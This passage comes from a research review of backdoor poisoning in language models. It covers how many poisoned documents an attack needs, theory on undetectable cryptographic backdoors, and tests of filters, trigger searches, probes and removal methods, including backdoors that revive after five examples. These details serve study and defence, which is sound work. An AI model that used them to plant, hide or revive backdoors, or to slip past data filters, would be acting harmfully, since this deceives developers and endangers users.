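The reliable command backdoor took 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish one, but only about 240 times as many tokens. At the lowest poisoning rate that had any effect, the attacker needed ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used, but only about 1.2 times as many tokens. Comparing document counts alone therefore exaggerates the difference.

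The researchers tried 250 poisoned documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes, and the command never appeared. The 250 figure therefore did not extend to this harder task, but these runs are a weak test of the original result because the documents were about an eighth as long as in the original experiment, the planted behaviour was different, and the models went through full post-training before the test.

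Three more of their runs are relevant to the dispute over whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. Each used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, but the models and datasets differed in size. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These rates fit neither explanation. They should be similar, or perhaps rise with model size, if only the number matters, and the smallest model should have the highest rate if only the share matters, since its dataset had the largest share of poisoned documents. With only one run per model and so much variation between runs, these results don't settle the question.

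Better evidence comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. This is a general bias rather than a backdoor. But because they varied model size and poisoning rate, and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, their results before post-training can be compared by the number of poisoned documents as well as by the share of training data that was poisoned.

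The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect much better than their share of the training data does. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the chosen company rose by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, a tenth of that rate, the 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The smallest model's preference rose by only 3.0 points at 0.001%. The match between token count and effect isn't as close for every pair of models.

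The share still matters for damage that needs no trigger and affects everything the model writes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

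where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They did not plant backdoors. Their result is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues, because clean text directly competes with random corruption but says almost nothing about what should follow a rare trigger.

### Harmful behaviour, filters and larger models

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a leading model, because producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data and the largest model they tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

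*Agentic Backdoors* shows that poisoned training data can make an agent run an attacker's script, which is about as serious as a backdoor in an agent can get. It does not show that a few hundred documents are enough to plant such a backdoor. The planted command was a fixed string, and the researchers did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to each computer or hide a different flaw in each program it writes.

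Its file-path backdoor also survived realistic post-training, a question that Souly and colleagues had left open. However, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. *Agentic Backdoors* found the opposite trend. The behaviours, poison and post-training all differed between the two studies, so either trend could be specific to its set-up.

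Neither Souly and colleagues nor *Agentic Backdoors* tested whether the poison would get through a developer's filters. The command poison went straight into an already filtered dataset. Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open model's data pipeline. The filters kept only 5.5% of the pages whose comments had made it into the extracted text. At that rate, an outsider would need about 4,500 such pages for 250 to remain. Some developers also have a model rewrite their web text. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. The plain prose of declarations might therefore survive rewriting better than the documents behind the 250 figure.

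Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than producing enough documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer. Employees who add data after filtering largely avoid this difficulty. Writing 250 documents would be little work for them, and even 500,000 may be feasible, since *Agentic Backdoors* used a language model to write its documents.

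None of the 2026 experiments resolves the objection about model size. The largest model in *Agentic Backdoors* has 4 billion parameters, less than a third the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues trained. For 420,000 poisoned tokens to be enough in a dataset of 10 trillion, the attack would have to work at a poisoning rate of 0.000004%, about a fortieth of the lowest rate at which they succeeded. They also tested only up to 40 tokens per parameter, and developers often train on many more.

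Evidence from other models is mixed. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned the instruction data of models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found all of them vulnerable, with no consistent effect of size. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In its tests of pretraining from scratch, ordinary data poisoning worked poorly even at a rate of 1%, ten times the rate Zhang and colleagues used.

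## What theory says about planting and ruling out backdoors

Experiments test particular triggers in particular models, while a proof can cover every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has trained yet. But those assumptions usually describe something much simpler than a real language model.

### Spare capacity

In the "halberd" example, no genuine review contained the word, so the attacker could set its weight freely without reducing the classifier's accuracy. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a general version of this idea for classifiers with two labels.

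The attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training data, each containing a trigger, which can be any change that doesn't alter an input's correct label. The learner then searches a fixed set of classifiers and picks any one that makes no mistakes on the combined data.

Whether this works depends on the classifier's memorization capacity, Manoj and Blum's term for the largest number of separate groups of inputs it can label in any way while still labelling genuine data perfectly. Suppose a word-count classifier has weights for 10,000 words, but genuine reviews use only 9,000. The other 1,000 weights are spare, so the capacity is at least 1,000, and the attacker could plant that many backdoors at once.

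If the capacity for the attacker's possible changes is zero, the attack must fail, because no available classifier fits both the clean data and the poison. If it is at least one, such a classifier exists, but the learner might choose another that fits the poison examples and ignores the trigger elsewhere. Enough poison examples rule this out. Up to a constant factor, the following number is sufficient:

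m = (VC + log(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can tolerate failure, and δ is the acceptable chance that the whole attack fails. VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the amount of clean data, so, as Manoj and Blum pointed out, poison could work even as a vanishing share of the training set.

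### Theory and the near-constant number

Four years after this result, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. The earlier result explains why extra clean data made so little difference, which is half of what they found.

The formula doesn't explain why larger models need no more poison than smaller ones, because the VC dimension grows with the model. With a VC dimension of a billion and ε at 0.1, m is about 10 billion poison examples, ignoring the constant factor. This is consistent with the experiments because the formula gives a number that is always enough, not the smallest that could work, but that makes it useless for estimating how many examples an attacker needs. The theorem also assumes a learner that makes no training errors, which doesn't describe a language model predicting web text.

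More recent theory is about how strong each poison example is. In the word-count classifier, a single review that repeated "halberd" 25 times would raise its weight by 0.1 × 0.88 × 25 = 2.2 in one pass, about as much as ten ordinary poison reviews did in three passes. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poison example is enough to plant a backdoor under certain conditions. It also notes that some earlier bounds on the attacker's error are impractical because, with only one poison example, they grow in proportion to the size of the dataset.

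Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the trade-off between the share of poisoned data, π, and the strength of the trigger, α, meaning how far it shifts an input. They analysed a single artificial neuron:

f(x) = w · x + (β ÷ 2) × (u · x)² + c

Without the squared term, this is a linear classifier. The poison tilts the weight vector w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π × α, and the trigger shifts the input by α, so the effect on the score is proportional to π × α². An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect.

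The squared term lets the neuron learn to detect the trigger if u points in the trigger's direction. The poison then makes β proportional to π × α², and the trigger changes the squared term by about α². The total effect is proportional to π × α⁴, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong for the same effect. On simulated data based on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it.

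This does not explain the near-constant number of poisoned examples, although Seddik and Seddik offer it as a mechanism. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the share of poison fell about 22-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest. According to the formula, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times as strong for the attack to work as well. Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen it, and the attack did not weaken. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it can express the amount of poison only as a share of the data, not as a number of examples.

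Poisoning more of the training data does not always help the attacker, either. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, in another simplified classifier, a higher poisoning rate strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one.

Halder and colleagues studied general damage from poisoning, not backdoors, but part of their theory is consistent with the theory on backdoors. In their simplified linear model, damage can grow in proportion to the poisoning rate when every feature appears in plenty of clean examples. When each feature appears in only a few, damage can grow with the square root of the rate, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold. A rare trigger is an extreme case because it appears in almost no clean examples.

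None of this work derives a figure near 250 or shows that the number must stay constant as models grow.

### Triggers and ordinary features

A model learns a trigger in the same way as it learns anything else, which makes triggers hard to define, let alone detect. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They didn't change the labels, which were still correct. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added.

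Some triggers arise without an attacker. A model trained on the untouched photographs can misclassify other objects as tennis balls when a small picture of a tennis ball appears in the image. The word "nobody" was a similar accidental trigger in text.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. They found such an assumption behind every defence they examined:

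| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poison examples look different inside the model | The attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poison does not help the model on clean data | The poison has correct labels |
| Useful natural features appear in more examples than the attacker can add | Many useful features are rare |

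Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. A successful backdoor takes this score from low to high, so at some point an extra poison example must make a large difference.

To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random halves of a dataset for each experiment. The assumption failed in one of eight experiments, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half the poison was more than enough to plant the backdoor, so adding one more poisoned example had almost no effect, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. Nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times, so the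 method would need an approximation that takes far less compute.

An insider could exploit this ambiguity by adding accurate, favourable examples about one company. A reviewer might find the resulting association and still be unable to tell whether anyone had planted it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives an even stronger limit on detection, but it assumes a more powerful attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

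The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code for a given message that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with the matching public key. The firm adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as the message and another as the signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it does nothing.

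A bank that only submits test applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can forge one, even given many valid signatures. An expert who examined the network's weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws the first layer's numbers from a rigged source that gives them a secret pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the proof relies on the assumption that this is infeasible. The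 firm activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key.

Further training might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but whose weights do not change under gradient descent. However, a bank that tried to retrain such a model would notice that nothing had changed.

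In all of this work, the attacker controls training itself, which describes a dishonest engineer or vendor much better than a contractor who writes examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably leave statistical traces. Their hidden-weights proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. Kaneko (2026) recounts in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that Draguns and colleagues later built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network used in most large language models, but they too edited the weights directly rather than the training data.

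A customer could supply the random numbers for training and require a mathematical proof that the vendor ran the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The arrangement is also much harder to use when the customer relies on the vendor's expertise to decide how to train.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

Kaneko proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection. Suppose the attacker labels examples according to a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If ordinary training on those examples produces a model that reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the model has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then run the same training to get a working trigger detector. If the rule is too hard to learn from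 examples, the attacker can't use it to plant a backdoor this way.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Both sets of models then scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

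This theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but a real defender may have none until someone uses the backdoor. If the trigger is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. Access to the weights allows smarter searches than guessing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee they will succeed. It also assumes that the poisoned inputs resemble the inputs that later set off the backdoor, so it doesn't cover poison like Wallace and colleagues' no-overlap examples.

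### Guarantees from a vote

Another approach limits the damage poisoned examples can do without having to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate slices and trains one classifier on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a slice based only on that example's content, so adding one example cannot move the others to different slices. All the classifiers then vote on how to classify each input.

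Suppose there are 1,000 slices, and the vote on an input is 700 to 300. Each inserted poison example enters one slice and can affect only that slice's classifier. In the worst case, 199 poison examples corrupt 199 classifiers that had voted with the majority, and the vote becomes 501 to 499. The answer stays the same whatever the poison contains. With 200, the vote could be tied. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

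(n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee in this case covers only 99 altered examples if ties go to the runner-up.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poison. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 insertions on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee it against only nine, because photographs are harder to learn from a small part of the training data.

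*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several slices. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N ÷ n poison examples in a dataset of N. If that is right, there may be little room for further progress, because voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learning method.

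Language models need enormous amounts of text, so n is large. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run into 1,000 slices would leave 260 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The developer would also have to run 1,000 models for every request. Voting on open-ended answers is awkward too, because two good answers rarely use the same words. The models could vote on one word at a time, but a single close vote could change the rest of the answer.

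A developer could instead start from one shared pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data. This would take less compute, but any poison in the pretraining data would reach every model in the vote.

The guarantee is also very cautious, because it assumes that one poison example can take over a whole slice. If it took about 250 to take over each small model, an attacker would need about 50,000 poison examples, spread evenly across about 200 slices, to overturn a 700 to 300 vote. A contractor would struggle to add that many unnoticed, but an engineer who runs the system could replace the models or change how it counts the votes.

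## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

Voting comes with a guarantee but is too expensive for large language models, so developers mostly depend on methods without one. They can check the data before training, examine the finished model, screen its inputs and outputs during use, or try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing and model auditing "significantly underdeveloped".

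### Filters for training data

Perplexity filters, which are among the simplest, remove passages that a language model predicts badly. They should catch the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poison. Readable poison is much harder to catch this way, and perplexity filtering missed most of Wallace and colleagues' poisoned reviews even though they were partly garbled.

Other filters compare a model's internal representations of the training examples. In activation clustering, the developer takes all the examples with one label, such as "positive", and sorts their representations into two groups. Complaints that carry a trigger and a false "positive" label may form the smaller group, because the model classifies them by the trigger rather than by the features it uses to recognize real praise. However, most of the text that language models train on has no labels to sort by.

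The spectral signature method looks for the direction v in which the representations vary most, and gives each example a score:

score = ((R − μ) · v)²

Here R is the example's representation and μ is the average over all examples. The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores. This works when the poison examples are displaced in the same direction, and when there are enough of them to determine v. If a share ε of the examples is displaced by a distance d, they increase the variance in that direction by

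ε × (1 − ε) × d²

Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and d is 10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the poison adds 4.75 to the variance in its direction, so v points towards it. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the poison adds only 0.000025, and v points somewhere else. Khaddaj and colleagues also noted that an attacker can design poison whose representations blend in with those of clean examples, and then neither method works well at any poisoning rate.

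A developer can also have a language model read the data and pick out suspicious examples. A model used this way missed nearly all of Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data, which contained no visible trigger. Visible triggers can also go undetected. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes AutoBackdoor, an attack in which language-model agents write trigger phrases that fit their context well enough to evade GPT-based detectors.

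### Ten million false alarms

Even an accurate filter has trouble with poison this rare. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean ones. A developer applies it to a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned share of the flagged documents is then

250 ÷ (250 + 0.01 × 999,999,750) ≈ 1 ÷ 40,000

The filter classifies about 99% of documents correctly but flags about 10 million clean ones. Reading those at a minute each would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.000025%.

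The developer could delete everything flagged without reading it. Losing 1% of a web dataset is probably acceptable, since quality filters often remove far more. A realistic filter would miss some poison, but might not have to catch it all. If it caught 80% of 250 poisoned documents, 50 would remain, and Souly and colleagues' attack was already unreliable with 100. But an attacker who expected this could write 1,250 documents and still get 250 through. Deleting the documents unread also means that nobody discovers the attack or looks for the person behind it.

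Checking flagged examples by hand is much more practical for small datasets. In a post-training dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned, the same filter would flag about 100 clean examples along with the 50, and one person could read them all in an afternoon. The difficulty is building a filter that catches most of the poisoned examples.

### A competition to find planted triggers

A developer who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a string that makes the model misbehave on many different prompts. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes this as the traditional way to detect backdoors in language models. The search is much like the one that found "zoning tapping fiennes", except that the defender runs it.

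In most tests of this method, the researchers who search for the trigger also planted it. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, had different people do the planting and the searching. They poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different trigger that unlocked harmful answers, and invited teams to find the triggers. Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model, in which a lower score means a more harmful answer. They added up each team's average scores on the five models.

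| String added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Random strings | 4.2 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's strings | −29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

(The score for random strings comes from a separate validation set of 500 questions.)

Krystof Mitka, who placed second, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the final exclamation mark of another. But four of the twelve entries did about as well as random strings, or worse.

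The top two entries compared the five models with one another. All five had started from the same weights, and each model's training data contained its own trigger's tokens unusually often, so the embeddings of those tokens had moved further than most. For four of the models, this comparison let the winning team cut the list of candidate tokens from 32,001 to between 33 and 62. The third-placed team instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined its best strings. The team's string for the fifth model had little effect.

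A real defender would rarely have several sibling models, each with a different backdoor. A company that trained its own model might compare it with a copy saved before post-training, but training on clean data also changes embeddings. The competition was easier than real detection in other ways. The teams knew that every model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, and a month before the deadline the organisers revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English. The poisoning rate was 25%, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr had first produced a reliable backdoor.

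For the fourth model, the winning team found a string that was more harmful than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that substitute words set off backdoors planted with several techniques. Such a string can expose harmful behaviour, but a developer can't use it to search the training data for the poison. It doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor either, because "zoning tapping fiennes" worked on a classifier that nobody had poisoned.

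A trigger may also have several parts. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only when all the parts are present. A search that improves a candidate trigger one token at a time may have little to guide it until it has found nearly all of them.

### Scanning a model for memorised poison

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft took another approach with a scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack. Language models memorise some of their training data, so a poisoned model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples. The scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for traces of the trigger.

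*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this first step on a backdoor triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 samples, each up to 30 tokens long, only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. It would not have triggered the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The paper's own method, which scores differences in internal activations, ranked that sample second. The samples it ranked first and third were numbers and arithmetic.

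This was one backdoor with an unusually diffuse trigger. The scanner may do much better when the trigger is a fixed string, because a model is more likely to repeat a string it has seen hundreds of times.

ICLScan, which *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also describes, works without access to the model's weights. The tester tries to teach the model a new trigger through examples in the prompt and measures how often this succeeds. Models with certain kinds of backdoor learn a second one more easily, so a high success rate suggests that the model may already have a backdoor.

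A scanner that looks for memorised poison will find nothing if the attacker edited the weights directly. Microsoft published such an attack, called Lazarus, in November 2026. *Lazare, veni foras* (Melfi, 2026) describes it as reprogramming dormant neurons, which are rarely active. Changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to create a backdoor, but Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found most of the backdoors, according to a Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026). That is encouraging for anyone who can have a capable agent inspect a model, but it doesn't show how well agents would find backdoors that came from poisoned data.

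### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of words. If the activations change when a trigger appears, a probe could detect the trigger before the model finishes its answer.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and found some features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they needed prompts with the trigger to find those features, and a defender who has such prompts already knows the trigger.

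They also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features from the information passed between layers did suppress the language switch.

In the post "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents", Anthropic researchers proposed a probe that is built from a handful of general questions and doesn't require the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the same idea could switch backdoors off. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, pushing activations along a direction calculated from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

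*LLM Forensics* found that detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour can involve different features, so the failure does not show that Anthropic's probe is a poor detector. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage this kind of steering does to a model's written answers.

### Screening inputs and outputs

Qi and colleagues, who created the structure and style triggers, also proposed a defence called ONION in 2021. It removes suspicious words from the input before the model reads it. Each word gets a score:

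suspicion = perplexity of the whole input − perplexity without the word

Suppose a review containing "cf" has a perplexity of 300, and deleting "cf" lowers it to 80. The word's score is the difference, 220, and ONION deletes any word that scores above a chosen threshold. ONION works poorly when the trigger is a rewritten sentence, because no single word reveals it. Unusual names and technical terms can also score highly in text that has no trigger.

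*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested ONION and several other defences against two attacks that poisoned the model's weights. ONION lowered the attack success rate inconsistently, and when it did, clean accuracy often fell too.

*CleanGen* (2024) works on the output instead. A backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants. CleanGen compares these probabilities with those from a second model and uses the second model's word where the difference is suspicious. The second model can be less capable, since its words are used only occasionally. It can even have a backdoor, as long as it is a different one. The tests did not cover two models with the same backdoor, which could easily happen if one company trained both on the same poisoned dataset.

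If an assistant receives a million requests a day, screening that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms a day, even on days when nobody uses the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to answer normally when the trigger appears. *Simulate and Eliminate* does this for known triggers and simulates a substitute when the trigger is unknown. *DUP* uses internal features to detect suspicious inputs, then trains the model to move away from its previous answers to them, so a backdoor may remain if the detector misses the inputs that activate it.

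Ordinary training on clean data requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor a detector, but it often does little to remove a backdoor. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, compared it with other defences on Llama 2 models that had been backdoored, using five attacks, to refuse any request containing a trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five attacks.

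| Defence | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Training on 200 clean examples | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Pruning | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| CROW | 51.4% | 68.4% |
| Pruning, then clean training | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| Li and Kim's method | 6.7% | 26.5% |

The paper reports 84.75% for the larger model without a defence, but the five results average 87.7%. Pruning deletes some of the model's weights. CROW trains the model to keep its internal state more consistent from layer to layer, because a trigger tends to make that state unstable.

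Li and Kim's own method works somewhat like a vaccine. They make six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. In each pair, they train one copy on clean data and the other on the same clean data plus a new backdoor, with a different trigger and behaviour for each pair. Subtracting the weights isolates the effect of the new poison:

Δᵢ = weights of poisoned copy i − weights of clean copy i

Both copies inherit any backdoor the suspicious model already had, so it largely cancels out when the copies are compared. Li and Kim then score each part of the network by how much it changed and how similar the changes were across the six pairs. They reset the highest-scoring parts (3% of the relevant channels in the smaller model) and train the model on 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

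The similarity part of the score, which gives the vaccine analogy most of its appeal, did little to remove the backdoor. In one test, scoring by size alone lowered the attack's success rate to 10.3%, scoring by similarity alone lowered it only to 77.0%, and combining the two lowered it to 10.7%. Using more pairs lowered the rate from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six.

Li and Kim report even lower success rates for a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers, including 2.1% for the smaller model. But three of those five attacks had worked less than 14% of the time before any defence. One of the more successful attacks also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 6.27 to 3.52, a drop that most developers would notice without a backdoor detector. The method raised the score to 5.68.

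*Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar method, Locphylax, which first plants known backdoors in the suspect model. This makes the unknown backdoors gather near the known ones in the model's internal representations. Locphylax then trains the model to give normal answers. The average attack success rate afterwards was 4.41%.

### Backdoors that return after five examples

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a report published in November on a Russian security news site, describes three new ways to disable backdoors. One is Li and Kim's vaccine-like method. Another has to be in place before training, so it can't help with a model that somebody has already poisoned. The developer adds several extra blocks to the network and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which a single setting can later switch off. In most tests on four families of models, this lowered the attack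 success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

The third method, also by Li and Kim, removes backdoors from adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a model without changing the original weights W:

adapted weights = W + β × B × A

B and A are thin matrices, and β is a fixed scale. The method estimates the directions along which the backdoor acts and removes them from the adapter without retraining. According to Antipov, it lowered the attack success rate from almost 100% to less than 10%.

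Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested whether the method had really removed the backdoor. They reproduced the method on a small model and then trained the cleaned adapter on five poisoned examples. After one pass through those examples, the backdoor worked 91.7% to 97.2% of the time. Two other recent methods failed in much the same way. One was *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which had worked in its original tests on five attacks and three models. The other, from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), failed even though it starts from a known trigger.

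A clean model trained on the same five examples had no working backdoor after one pass, so the cleaned adapters had kept some trace of the old backdoor. But after a second pass, the clean model's backdoor worked 100% of the time. An attacker who can add five examples and have the model train on them twice doesn't need an old backdoor. The practical danger is mostly that later training might revive a backdoor sooner than the developer expects, although Fu and Gao did not test whether training on clean data could revive one.

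They also designed a stronger method that removes more directions and replaces them with parts of a known clean adapter. In a test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, it kept the success rate near zero after one pass, but the rate was 43% after two.

### Known kinds of backdoor and attackers who adapt

A defence's score depends largely on which backdoors researchers choose to test. Fu and Gao's simplest method removes a single direction, which they can estimate by adding polite phrases such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts. On an adapter with three fixed triggers, this lowered the attack success rate from 61.8% to zero on 1,000 test samples, without any knowledge of the triggers. When the trigger was a sentence with a double negative, the backdoor still worked 54.2% of the time. On another company's model with 4 billion parameters, removing a single direction lowered the success rate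 only from 17.5% to 16.2%, apparently because the backdoor was spread over many directions in that model.

Searching with the polite phrases also yields a direction to remove when there is no backdoor. Fu and Gao applied the method to a clean adapter that someone might use to get short answers. The average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, compared with 141 for the original model, so the method undid most of the adapter's effect on length. They recommend checking for signs of a backdoor first, which means the method still depends on detection.

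Attackers can also try to adapt to a defence they know about, but this doesn't always work. Fu and Gao simulated an attacker who repeatedly removed the main direction during training, so that the backdoor would have to form elsewhere. Fu and Gao's method still completely removed the backdoor produced by a mild version of this attack. A more aggressive version stopped the backdoor from forming. The simulated attacker controlled the training process, which a contractor who only writes examples would not.

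In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, foreign agents steal engineers' credentials, learn how a company's data filters work and write poisoned training data that passes them. An engineer who maintains those filters would already know how they work. Banerjee and Aarne add that the attackers could make the backdoor require a second trigger, such as a particular customer's name, that never appears in the company's own tests. The backdoor would then stay inactive even if a tester typed the first trigger by chance.

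## Poisoning attempts seen outside the laboratory

The foreign agents in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario are fictional, but outsiders have been feeding hostile data to real AI systems for years. Some wanted to deliver spam, and others to embarrass a company or damage the whole industry. To show that one of them had planted a backdoor, an investigator would need evidence that the data reached the training set and changed the model, and that the change appears only with a trigger. The table shows how much of this the public evidence establishes in four of the best-known cases.

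| Case | Did hostile data get in? | Did it change the model? | Was there a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
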